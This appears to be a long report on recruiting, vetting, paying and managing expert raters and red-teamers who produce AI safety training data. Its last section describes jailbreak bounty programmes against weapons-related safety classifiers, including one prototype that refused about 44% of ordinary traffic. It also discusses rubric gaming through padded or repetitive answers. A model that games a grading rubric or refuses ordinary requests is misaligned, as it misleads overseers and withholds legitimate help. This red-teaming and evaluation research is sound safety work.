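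Help during onboarding varies. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker's first-person account, newcomers could join a Zoom room where five people answered questions all day. Victoria, a communications expert, told Bianet that her start with an unnamed talent broker was isolating, with no human guidance. Mercor has automated much of the setup. In a customer story published by Slack, it describes software that picks suitable experts, sends their contracts and opens the right channels for them.

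### What experts earn

Advertised rates vary widely by field and platform.

| Work | Hourly pay | Platform and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mercor, January 2026 | Mint |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mercor, January 2026 | Mint |
| Video editor | up to $45 | Mercor, January 2026 | Mint |
| Average of all experts | $85 | Mercor, October 2025 | Kim |
| Engineering, legal, medical and finance specialists | $75 to $150 | DataAnnotation, August 2026 | Contrary Research |
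| Generalists | $25 to $50 | DataAnnotation, August 2026 | Contrary Research |

A few people earn far more, up to the $1,000 an hour in Advisor Perspectives' headline. For many others, pay falls over time. Katya's third project resembled her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to write prompts that made the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly every worker whom 科技迷M's feature quotes or describes had a similar experience.

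For a targeted safety fix, though, expert rates are a minor cost. At $150 an hour plus a 35% mark-up, the 250 hours needed for 500 psychiatrist-written demonstrations would cost about $51,000. A developer could pay double without much trouble, and probably should if that brings in better clinicians.

Pay affects who takes this work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average 2025 rate. Some contractors fit the work around a job, and others can't get more hours. The Wall Street Journal interviewed a lawyer who took Mercor projects in slow months and a journalist who worked 20 to 30 hours a week after a layoff. These contractors may be excellent raters, but they are not a random sample of their professions, and clinicians with full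 waiting lists are the least likely to have time for the work.

### Why a credential is not enough

A psychiatrist can question her patients, but as a rater she has only a transcript. She has to notice mistakes in fluent prose, apply the developer's policy even where she would act differently in her own clinic, and explain her grade clearly enough for a stranger to use it. Medical training prepares her for only part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the job as essentially editorial work, judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured.

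OpenAI vetted experts unusually strictly for *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management, followed by a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The average expert had 14 years' experience. OpenAI then had more people from the same occupations compare finished pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. They agreed 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must reflect taste, since graders also weighed style and layout, so the figure doesn't mean that vetting failed. But a developer that hires one senior expert per answer shouldn't assume that another would have given the same grade.

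There is little evidence on whether screening tests help. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested the raters who produced its training data, then hired a second group from the same vendors without a test. The screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time and the unscreened ones about 77%. This gives no sign that the test helped, but it doesn't prove the test useless, because the groups were small and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

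The evidence for AI interviews comes from hiring customer-service staff. Metaview's *Are AI interviewers better than humans?* (2025) cites an experiment with 70,000 applicants in which an AI voice recruiter outperformed human recruiters. Metaview sells recruiting software, so it has a commercial interest in this result. More importantly, the result may not apply to raters, because a spoken interview tests skills that customer-service staff use on the job, while raters mostly read and judge alone.

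Raters sometimes need knowledge that no diploma certifies. In 2022 Surge rechecked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. Contrary Research gives the example of a sarcastic comment, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite", which a rater had labelled as love. Surge sells data labelling, so it had an interest in finding errors, but the example is convincing. A teenager who jokes about wanting to die can mislead a rater in the same way, and a youth worker who knows how teenagers write might judge those conversations better than a professor of psychiatry.

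Some tasks also need less expertise than they seem to. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents working in electronic health records, drew its cases from consultations that specialists had already answered. It recruited 11 clinicians, mostly internists with five to twelve years' experience, through Stanford's networks to check that the test stayed faithful to the specialists' answers and introduced no danger to patients. A developer could divide psychiatric work the same way, with a few senior psychiatrists settling the hard cases in writing and less specialised clinicians checking new answers against those decisions.

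The most direct test is a paid trial on the real task. Each candidate grades answers that the developer's senior clinicians have already graded, and the developer counts how often the grades match. A short trial can easily misjudge candidates. Suppose the developer wants to accept raters who agree with its clinicians 80% of the time and reject those who agree only 70% of the time. A trial with 20 answers and a pass mark of 16 would accept about 24% of the weaker group and reject about 37% of the stronger one. With 100 answers and a pass mark of 75, those errors fall to about 16% and 9%. At five minutes an answer, the longer trial takes more than eight hours and costs about $1,250 per candidate at $150 an hour.

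Longer vetting before admission is worth the money for a panel of 12. For hundreds of raters, it makes more sense to run a short trial, admit people provisionally and keep assessing them during their first days of paid work. Vendors may already know who would pass. Kim describes Mercor collecting data on which raters produce the labels that others agree with most, and a developer could ask to see those records before paying for its own trial.

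### Dangerous knowledge and disturbing material

In most fields a bad hire produces bad labels, but in virology, chemistry or computer intrusion they could also learn something dangerous. Red-teamers see which prompts get past the safeguards and may receive the harmful answer, and a rubric for recognising a workable recipe has to describe one. The usual checks on identity and criminal record miss much of this risk, because a dangerous applicant may have real qualifications and no criminal record.

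A developer should confirm the person's job directly with the employer, take references from people it already trusts and ask about affiliations. It should also limit what each expert sees and keep the material on machines it controls. For cyber specialists, a history of reporting software flaws responsibly may be better evidence than a degree. Nationality can also matter, since US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. For questions about nuclear weapons, Anthropic turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists already held the necessary clearances. These checks take much longer than 45 minutes, which is a reason to use a small panel that the developer recruits itself. Vendors' files can also leak. Bianet reports that a breach connected with Mercor exposed recorded interviews and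 facial data, and a list of the virologists who test a model's safeguards would interest malicious actors.

Protecting raters who read disturbing material matters more than being suspicious of them. *I Work in Hollywood* describes a first task of reading a user's conversation with a chatbot and grading the assistant from 1 to 5 against a rulebook. Users asked questions such as "Am I lovable?" A television worker can learn such a rulebook, but the hiring process described above would not show whether they could do this work for weeks without harm. Bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included psychological harm from disturbing content.

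An applicant who knows only a project's codename can't give informed consent to read about suicide or child abuse. The developer can stay anonymous and still have the vendor describe the material before anyone signs. It should also let people leave such a project without losing their place in the pool, since otherwise those who need the money will stay.

Counselling, limits on daily exposure, and changes to the Insightful software would all help. The software prompts workers to confirm that they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Someone who has just read a stranger's suicide plan may need longer than that before opening the next conversation, and the developer should pay for that time.

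## How fast a pool of experts can grow

A developer that needs several hundred clinicians quickly will probably ask vendors how many they have. Vendors may count everyone who ever registered, or only those who worked last week, are on one project or are qualified for a particular specialist task. Mercor has more than 150 times as many registered people as people who work in a given week.

### Four counts of the same pool

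Mercor claimed more than 5 million domain experts on its website in July 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, put Mercor's talent pool at over 300,000, with more than 100,000 contractors hired to date and more than 30,000 active each week. Contrary Research gives the same weekly figure for October 2025, so Sacra's numbers probably date from about then. Mercor's chief executive talks about a network of 100,000, which is presumably everyone the company has ever hired. Mercor may have reached 5 million by counting everyone who created a profile, in which case most have probably never passed an interview. By February 2025 it had assessed 468,000 applicants and conducted a little over 100,000 interviews.

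Other vendors' totals are no easier to interpret, and none measures how many people would respond if contacted today. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, estimated in 2025 that the company worked with more than a million contractors, according to a company profile by AI Engineer, but Sacra's *Surge AI* gives about 50,000 expert contractors. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Turing has a pool of over 3 million developers.

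The weekly count is more useful, but it leaves out how long people work. In October 2025 Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour. That pays for about 17,600 hours a day, or three to four hours a week for each of 30,000 people, depending on whether the payouts cover five days or seven. By mid-2026 the payout had reached $4 million a day at about $95 an hour. If the weekly count was still about 30,000, as reported that year, that was enough for seven to ten hours each. Either people were working much longer or the 30,000 figure was out of date.

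Single projects can be very large. Some OpenAI projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media. A Mercor project for Meta peaked at more than 5,000 people in 2025. The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers for Google across seven to ten contracting firms, but this figure covers all of Google's projects and comes from one person who works with the raters.

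Projects of that size are good for finding rare faults. It might take 100,000 long conversations to find 100 instances of a fault, but ten thousand contractors could read ten each in less than two hours, at ten minutes a conversation. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily already do something similar, reading real ChatGPT conversations and scoring the replies, including for sycophancy. But someone still has to say what the chatbot should have told the user in those 100 conversations, and for that the developer needs to know how many of its raters are qualified to judge a reply to a suicidal person.

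Vendors don't seem to publish how many experts they have for any specialist task. The best indication comes from Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026), which describes Project Stagecraft, run by Handshake for OpenAI. One contractor said that the project had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. A spreadsheet sent to contractors listed 439 rows of occupations, from commercial pilots to soil scientists. That is an average of seven to nine people per occupation, though the numbers surely varied, and some occupations may have had a hundred people and others none. A project can therefore employ thousands of experts and still have only a handful in a given field.

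### How quickly pools have grown and shrunk

Semafor's *OpenAI hired ~1,000 contractors over the past six months* (2023) gives an early benchmark of roughly 40 recruits a week on average. The recruits worked remotely around the world, and about 40% were programmers.

Google's raters are a better-documented case because workers described the growth from inside. Their accounts appear in a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", a grade above its generalists that included some people with doctorates. The number of super raters later grew to almost 2,000. After rolling layoffs, super raters and generalists together numbered about 1,500 by September 2025.

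Google increased its number of super raters eightyfold, but their expertise did not grow in proportion, so the headcount overstated the growth of the expert pool. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in late 2024, had less than a week of training, and one day she had to enter details on chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Another super rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had "no knowledge" of them. By then, Google had told contractors working on Gemini, its chatbot, to stop skipping prompts outside their field and instead rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Google said the ratings are one of many signals it uses to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models.

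Handshake grew faster still. According to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, its annualised revenue from AI training was $5 million to $10 million a few months after it entered the business in 2025. It reached $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion later that year. Revenue allows a rough estimate of hours worked, though not of headcount. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances. If Handshake pays out the same share, at an average of $85 an hour, revenue of $1 billion a year would buy about 150,000 hours of work a week. Handshake could recruit from its college network, an advantage that few rivals share.

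Adding people to a project doesn't always get more work done. Victoria, the communications expert Bianet interviewed, was billing 20 hours a week when the client cut the time allowed for each task and the project's workforce tripled. Over her last two weeks she billed three hours in total, because other people took new tasks within seconds. She suspected the client wanted enough people waiting that no task ever sat idle. A client in a hurry might well want that, but people aren't paid to wait, and those with better options leave, as Victoria did.

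Pools shrink much faster than they grow. Katya, a writer featured in *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine), had been working for two days when her first project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. (科技迷M posted a translation of the article, and beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* has the opening in English.) Musen, the Meta project with more than 5,000 people, ended in November 2025, after managers had told workers that it would run to the end of the year. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* quotes an email that gave "project scope changes" as the reason. Mercor then offered the same people a project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, and two of them said the work looked much the same. Mercor called the information inaccurate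 but wouldn't say which part.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, tried to replace one kind of rater with another. In September 2025 it laid off around 500 generalist "AI tutors", and The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) describes the team's Slack channel falling from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 in a few hours. The company promised to "immediately surge" its specialist tutors tenfold. It was still recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians in early 2026, and then paused, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June. Days later an internal note described a team that included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Whether that amounts to a tenfold increase depends on how many specialists xAI started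 with, which it hasn't said. If most of the thousand people left after the layoffs were specialists, the team had shrunk. In any case, xAI cut the generalists in a day, and nine months later the specialists still numbered in the hundreds.

### What slows growth

Most of the documented surges drew on people who were short of work. In August 2025, according to a feature posted by 科技迷M, Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen 26%. That makes it easier to recruit writers and recent graduates, but not busy psychiatrists. The United States has some tens of thousands of psychiatrists. If there are 40,000, one in a hundred is willing to do this work, and half of those pass a trial, the developer ends up with 200. To get more, it would have to recruit abroad or accept psychologists and crisis counsellors for the less difficult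 cases.

The same difference affects how many hours people can give. Katya's managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and she and her colleagues dropped whatever they were doing to get some. A vendor could double the output of people like that overnight by giving them more to do, so the three or four hours a week in Mercor's 2025 figures partly reflect a lack of tasks. A clinician with a full practice may have five spare hours a week, mostly in the evening, and more notice won't raise that to twenty.

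Hiring also takes time, though less than it used to. Contrary Research puts the average time to fill an ordinary job at about 63 days. Rachael Sawyer, one of Google's raters, started a week after a recruiter messaged her. Katya waited a few weeks between her interview and her first offer. Checking a clinician's licence and running a trial would add some days, but the developer can do both for many people at once.

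Review is harder to do in parallel. On Stagecraft, Handshake reviewed every piece of work twice, with an industry expert checking the job-specific details in one of the reviews, and OpenAI then reviewed it a third time. A new pilot on the project therefore needs another pilot to check the work. Reviewers have to be at least as good as the people they review, so they come from the same small supply. Every experienced person who becomes a reviewer is one fewer rater.

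Often, though, the experts are ready before the client is. Mimi, a television writer in the same feature, heard for five weeks that her Mercor project was about to start. When it did, the requirements had grown and the time allowed for each task had shrunk. One of Google's raters said that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to apply them consistently, and Victoria complained of shifting rubrics. Nobody outside those projects knows the reasons for the delays. But a developer that hires a thousand people before finishing its instructions will pay them to wait or to produce data that it later throws away.

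### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer wants 10,000 preference comparisons on long conversations with users who feel hopeless, and that two clinicians judge each one separately. Reading the conversation and weighing two replies takes 20 minutes, four times as long as for a short exchange. The 20,000 judgements take about 6,670 hours. If each clinician works five hours a week, 170 clinicians finish in about eight weeks and 1,000 finish in under two. At $150 an hour, either group costs about $1 million before any vendor's mark-up.

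That leaves out several things. Some judgements will need redoing, say one in five, which brings the total to 8,000 hours. Each clinician has to spend perhaps five hours learning the behaviour policy and practising before their work counts. And before any of them starts, the developer has to recruit them and finish the instructions, which might take three weeks if all goes well. The schedule then follows from a short formula:

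weeks = waiting time + (onboarding hours ÷ weekly hours) + (total hours of judging ÷ (clinicians × weekly hours))

The total is 13.4 weeks (3 + 1 + 9.4) for 170 clinicians and 5.6 weeks (3 + 1 + 1.6) for 1,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Weeks with 170 clinicians | Weeks with 1,000 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Each clinician gives ten hours a week, not five | 8.2 | 4.3 |
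| One clinician judges each comparison, not two | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Nothing needs redoing | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Clinicians already know the policy | 12.4 | 4.6 |
| Clinicians and instructions are ready on day one | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| The developer needs 1,000 comparisons, not 10,000 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

With 170 clinicians, judging takes up most of the schedule, so adding weekly hours or reducing the work saves a lot of time. With 1,000, most of the schedule is waiting, and doubling everyone's hours saves less time than having people and instructions ready at the start. This comparison probably makes the larger pool look faster than it would be, because finding 1,000 clinicians would take longer than finding 170. At OpenAI's early pace of about 40 recruits a week, finding 1,000 would take six months.

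When the pool is small, asking for a tenth of the data saves more time than any other single change, and it makes the pool's size almost irrelevant. With 1,000 comparisons, a pool of 170 clinicians finishes less than a week later than a pool of 1,000. If the 170 are also available on day one and the instructions are finished, they need about two weeks, including onboarding. A thousand comparisons may not be enough to fix this fault, but a few hundred or a few thousand good examples have changed a model's behaviour in experiments, so the small order is worth trying first.

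The formula assumes that somebody can check the work as fast as it arrives. Suppose senior psychiatrists check one judgement in five and spend ten minutes on each, which takes about 670 hours in total. A dozen of them, each giving ten hours a week, would need 5.6 weeks. They can keep up with 170 clinicians, whose judging takes more than nine weeks. With 1,000 clinicians, the judging ends after 1.6 weeks but the checking continues for another four, so the whole effort takes 9.6 weeks instead of 5.6. On these assumptions, adding clinicians beyond about 290 saves no time unless the developer also finds more senior psychiatrists. It would need about 42 senior psychiatrists to keep pace with 1,000 clinicians.

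A larger pool also costs more. With rework and onboarding, the total is about $1.3 million for 170 clinicians and nearly $2 million for 1,000. If the developer also gives every candidate the eight-hour paid trial, at $1,250 each, and half of them pass, it has to test 340 people to get 170 and 2,000 to get 1,000, which raises the totals to about $1.75 million and $4.45 million. A pool of 290 would cost about $2.1 million and, with a dozen seniors checking the work, would finish in the same week as the pool of 1,000.

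## Collecting comparisons, grades and red-team prompts

Clinicians can't start until they have something to work from, so the developer writes the rater instructions first.

### Turning the policy into instructions

The behaviour policy might require the chatbot to support people in distress without encouraging hopelessness. A clinician comparing two replies in 20 minutes can't apply that rule directly, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as encouraging hopelessness. The instructions have to break the rule into questions that a rater can answer from the text, such as whether the reply agrees, outright or by implication, that the user's situation can't improve.

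Each question needs worked examples that give a reply, the right answer and the reason. Suppose the question is whether a reply agrees with a user's hopeless prediction. "You're right, some lives just don't get better" is a yes. "I can't argue with that" is also a yes if the user has just said that nothing will ever change, though a hurried rater might take it for politeness. "That sounds unbearable" is a no, because it acknowledges the feeling without agreeing with the prediction. The second and third examples are the useful ones, since raters would get the first right without help.

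In some edge cases, the wording of the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, a user with terminal cancer may be correct that they won't recover, and a chatbot that contradicts them is being dishonest. For that user, the instructions could have raters check whether the reply treats the remaining time as worthless. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so the document needs an owner who answers raters' questions every day and adds the answers to it. Each judgement should also include the version number of the instructions, so that the developer can find and redo the ones that a change affects.

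Raters also need an order of priority for when one answer is better in one way and worse in another. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how six Polish research institutions built a family of Polish language models and the preference comparisons used to train them. Their raters ranked answers on correctness and helpfulness, and considered safety, fairness and fluency only when answers were otherwise about equally good. This order suits a question about tax forms, but for a suicidal user a developer should probably put safety first, because a rater who followed the Polish order could reward an informative but dangerous reply.

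Raters should also skip items they can't judge. The Polish project let them skip up to 40% of ranking tasks and 5% of rating tasks when they couldn't verify an item or lacked the specialist knowledge it needed. Google's contractors, however, had to rate whatever parts they understood. A generous skip limit reduces output somewhat, but skipping an item does less harm than guessing.

### Pilot and calibration

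The developer learns whether the document works by watching people use it on gold items, which are tasks with an answer agreed in advance. In the Polish project, outside candidates first passed a screening exercise in which they rated answers, corrected bad ones and justified low scores. Everyone who would label data, including the project's own staff, then rated and ranked 100 gold items. Raters received individual reports and discussed their mistakes in groups, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts went on to real work. Labelling began in September 2024, and by 22 October the project had released the fourth version of its dataset, with 57,374 preference pairs. The prompts may have taken months to prepare beforehand, and most of the questions were not clinical, but this suggests that calibration needn't delay a project for long.

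Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used a smaller, more stable team to build GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 conversations for training and testing safety classifiers, sorted into a safe category and 15 categories of harm. A data company supplied a core of 20 to 30 long-term raters, who trained on the categories, did trial work and took a qualifying exam. The researchers read the first 200 conversations and sent back any batch with many errors. After that, a random sample of new work was inspected every day. A developer that keeps the same raters doesn't have to teach the same edge cases again for each project.

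Mo and colleagues also reduced the amount of human work. Three models from different companies labelled every conversation, and the researchers accepted a label only when all three agreed on whether the conversation was unsafe and on exactly which harms it contained. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, which left 12,327 for people to label. At three minutes per conversation, 25 raters would each need about 25 hours. But no rater sees a conversation that all three models mislabel in the same way. For example, all three might classify a reply as supportive when it gently agrees with a user who feels hopeless. A developer that copies this method should therefore also send clinicians a few hundred randomly chosen conversations on which the models agreed.

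The pattern of mistakes on gold items shows what to fix. If 18 of 20 clinicians miss the same item, the instruction or the agreed answer is probably wrong. If one clinician misses many items that the others get right, that person needs more training or a different task. A developer that already gives candidates a paid trial of 100 answers can use the same answers for calibration, which saves each clinician a day.

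### Running the comparisons

On a comparison screen, the rater sees the conversation so far and two or more answers in random order, with nothing to show which model wrote each. The rater picks or ranks them and sometimes adds a reason. Kocoń and colleagues used one program for single questions and another for live conversations, in which the rater chose the best of three replies and continued from it for four to ten turns. The live version is needed to find faults that appear only in long conversations, even though clinicians then spend much of their paid time typing.

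Graders may still be able to identify a model when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues, who ran blind comparisons for the GDPval benchmark, warn that graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, while Grok sometimes gave its own name. A clinician who can tell which reply comes from the corrected model may favour it because they want the correction to have worked.

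Ranking several answers produces far more data than scoring them one at a time. In the Polish project, 8,757 rankings, typically of four answers, produced 55,067 preference pairs, while 10,242 separate ratings produced only 2,307. The real gap is smaller because pairs from the same ranking overlap. Raters who found all four answers unsatisfactory could write their own, which was ranked first and raised the maximum from six pairs per ranking to ten. The average was 6.3 pairs, so if these rules account for every pair, raters wrote their own answer in at least one in 14 rankings on average. This rate is useful for developers to track because a high one suggests switching to demonstrations.

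The rating method could also favor unsafe answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including safety, and the answer with the higher average won. An answer that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.4 and beat a safe answer that scored 4 throughout. For safety data, a failing safety score should disqualify an answer regardless of its average.

**Choosing the prompts.** Most of the 10,985 prompts in the Polish corpus were written by hand by 33 people. The project also machine-translated existing English preference data, but only about 5% of the translated examples passed human checking, so a developer shouldn't count on translation to extend a safety fix to other languages quickly. To get varied answers, the researchers sometimes told the models to be biased, misleading or unhelpful. This easily produces bad answers, but clinicians learn nothing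 new from rejecting an obviously cruel reply, and the reward model probably doesn't either. It is better to pay clinicians to compare replies that the chatbot would plausibly give.

For the hopeless-user fault, the best prompts are real conversations in which it occurred, provided the developer has the right to use them. Clinicians can add variations, along with conversations in which the user is sad but in no danger, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to treat all sadness as an emergency. Somebody also has to decide who reads the prompts. Kocoń and colleagues gave toxic and controversial prompts only to staff with extra training at NASK, a Polish research institute, and sent neutral ones to outside contractors. This protects the contractors but leaves a few people to read all the worst material.

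**Recording how strong a preference is.** A simple choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the preferred one is. In 2023, Meta's raters for Llama 2 also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. When training the reward model, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the penalty, and used a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the other, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin, as in the earlier example. With a margin of 1, it rises to 0.69, the negative logarithm of 0.5, so training pushes the scores further apart. Marking strength takes a clinician a few seconds, but one person's "better" can be another's "slightly better".

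**Collecting in batches.** A reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. As the chatbot is trained, its answers become less like the ones raters compared, so the old comparisons become less useful. Meta therefore collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from the latest version, and Anthropic had used a similar weekly schedule in 2022. Developers have published little about how they do this for current models. The Polish project compared answers from its own fine-tuned models with answers from other organisations' open models.

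A developer correcting the hopeless-user fault might order 2,000 comparisons of the released chatbot's replies, retrain it, and then order 2,000 more of the new version's replies. If it ordered all 4,000 at the start, clinicians would spend half their time on mistakes that the first retraining might have removed. Ordering in batches leaves reviewers without work while the model trains, but this matters less to clinicians who work a few evenings a week than to contractors who depend on the income.

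### Grading with a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, is a public test that grades safety-relevant answers with expert rubrics. According to TechRound, it contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, each ending with a question that the model has to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations came from a language model and others from people trying to make models fail. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, adds that most were model-generated, and that OpenAI filtered conversations for realism, relevance and consistency before any physician wrote a rubric. Filtering first kept physicians from spending hours writing criteria for conversations that OpenAI would then discard.

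A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties then wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. A criterion is worth up to ten points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. Each physician covered an average of 19 conversations. If writing the criteria for one conversation takes half an hour, each physician worked just under ten hours and the group worked 2,500 hours, which would cost $375,000 at $150 an hour.

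GPT-4.1 then applies the criteria to each answer and gives the conversation a score between 0 and 1. Testing another chatbot takes no additional physician time, but most of the criteria fit only the conversation they were written for. One subset instead applies 34 standard criteria to 3,671 conversations. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care, and several physicians validated each one. A developer in a hurry would do better with standard criteria like these, because a dozen psychiatrists could agree on a short list in a few days.

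Suppose a user in Britain, an hour into a conversation, writes that nothing is ever going to change. One reply is "After losing your job and then the flat, I can see why you'd think that, and maybe you're right. I'm here as long as you want to talk." Another is "I don't believe that's true, though I can hear that it feels true tonight. Are you thinking about killing yourself? You can ring Samaritans free at any hour, and I'd like you to do that now." An invented rubric scores the two replies as follows.

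| Criterion | Points | "Maybe you're right" reply | "I don't believe that's true" reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Disagrees, without lecturing, that nothing can improve | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Names a person or service the user can reach now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks up something the user said earlier | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agrees or implies that nothing will improve | −10 | −10 | 0 |
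| Refuses to discuss the subject | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (maximum 27) | | −7 | 24 |
| Score (total ÷ 27, with a floor of 0) | | 0 | 0.89 |

The "maybe you're right" reply is warm and attentive, and a layperson might well prefer it. Its score depends on whether the grading model treats "maybe you're right" as only sympathy, in which case the reply gets 3 points out of 27, or 0.11. Psychiatrists should specify in the instructions how to grade that phrase before a model applies the rubric to thousands of replies.

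The floor of zero makes sense for a test, but in training it can hide differences between replies. A reply that agrees with the user and also refuses to talk would total −16 and score 0, the same as a reply that totals −7, so the chatbot would get no credit for improving from the first to the second. Training also rewards whatever earns points, whether or not it helps, so a chatbot trained hard on this rubric might ask about suicide in every message, even after the user has answered. Clinicians therefore need to read some of the highest-scoring replies after each round and add criteria for the tricks they find.

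Some work is too varied for a fixed list of criteria, so experts have to compare whole pieces of work. For GDPval, OpenAI asked specialists to compare models' documents, spreadsheets and slides with a human professional's versions. It took three samples from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so at $150 an hour, grading one model would cost about $300,000 unless graders saved time by ranking several pieces together.

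Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which puts the grader about three quarters of the way from chance to expert-level agreement. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It also agreed less with people when it graded OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models grade their own writing more favourably. A developer correcting its chatbot should therefore probably use a grader from a different model family. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method.

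### Paying people to break the model

Anthropic relied on crowd workers for its red-team prompts in 2022. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, it has since turned to bounties, which pay for results.

The first large red-teaming bounty programme tested classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes for software flaws (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Of 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Only about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. At that rate, a developer would need nearly 900 applications to get 200 active red-teamers.

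Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic chose questions that were not hazardous, and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got answered. Over two months, it paid out $95,000. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. That comes to about $20 an hour, less than DataAnnotation pays generalists. Presumably many took part for the chance of a large prize, or because they enjoyed it.

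The yield was 113 reports, or one for every 42 hours. None got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about a system that people would be willing to use. The grading also had a flaw. A model scored the answers against rubrics, and some of the best-scoring reports earned their points through the sheer length of rambling answers. A chatbot in training can learn to do the same, which is a reason to penalize padding in any rubric.

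In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat messages and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post shows that 339 people passed the first question, so more had probably tried. The defences held for five days. Then four entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They shared $55,000, and the other participants were unpaid. The public event attracted a similar amount of effort to the two-month bounty, in a week and for less money, though Anthropic couldn't choose who took part and announced cash prizes only on the third day.

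Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested later versions in the same way, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They raised the reward for universal attacks and cut it for narrow ones. They gave participants earlier questions with their grading rubrics, which improved the reports. They stopped giving out credits for Anthropic's models because the credits had encouraged misuse of the programme, and they counted only the queries of people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, using about 198,000 queries. They found one serious weakness, which took its finder 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

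The single weakness found in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to show how much safer the final system is. An older version had shown 13 in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably better than the old one, but these figures don't show that it is better than the two intermediate versions. Bounties can also miss weaknesses that more determined people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak that got one of the intermediate versions to answer in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

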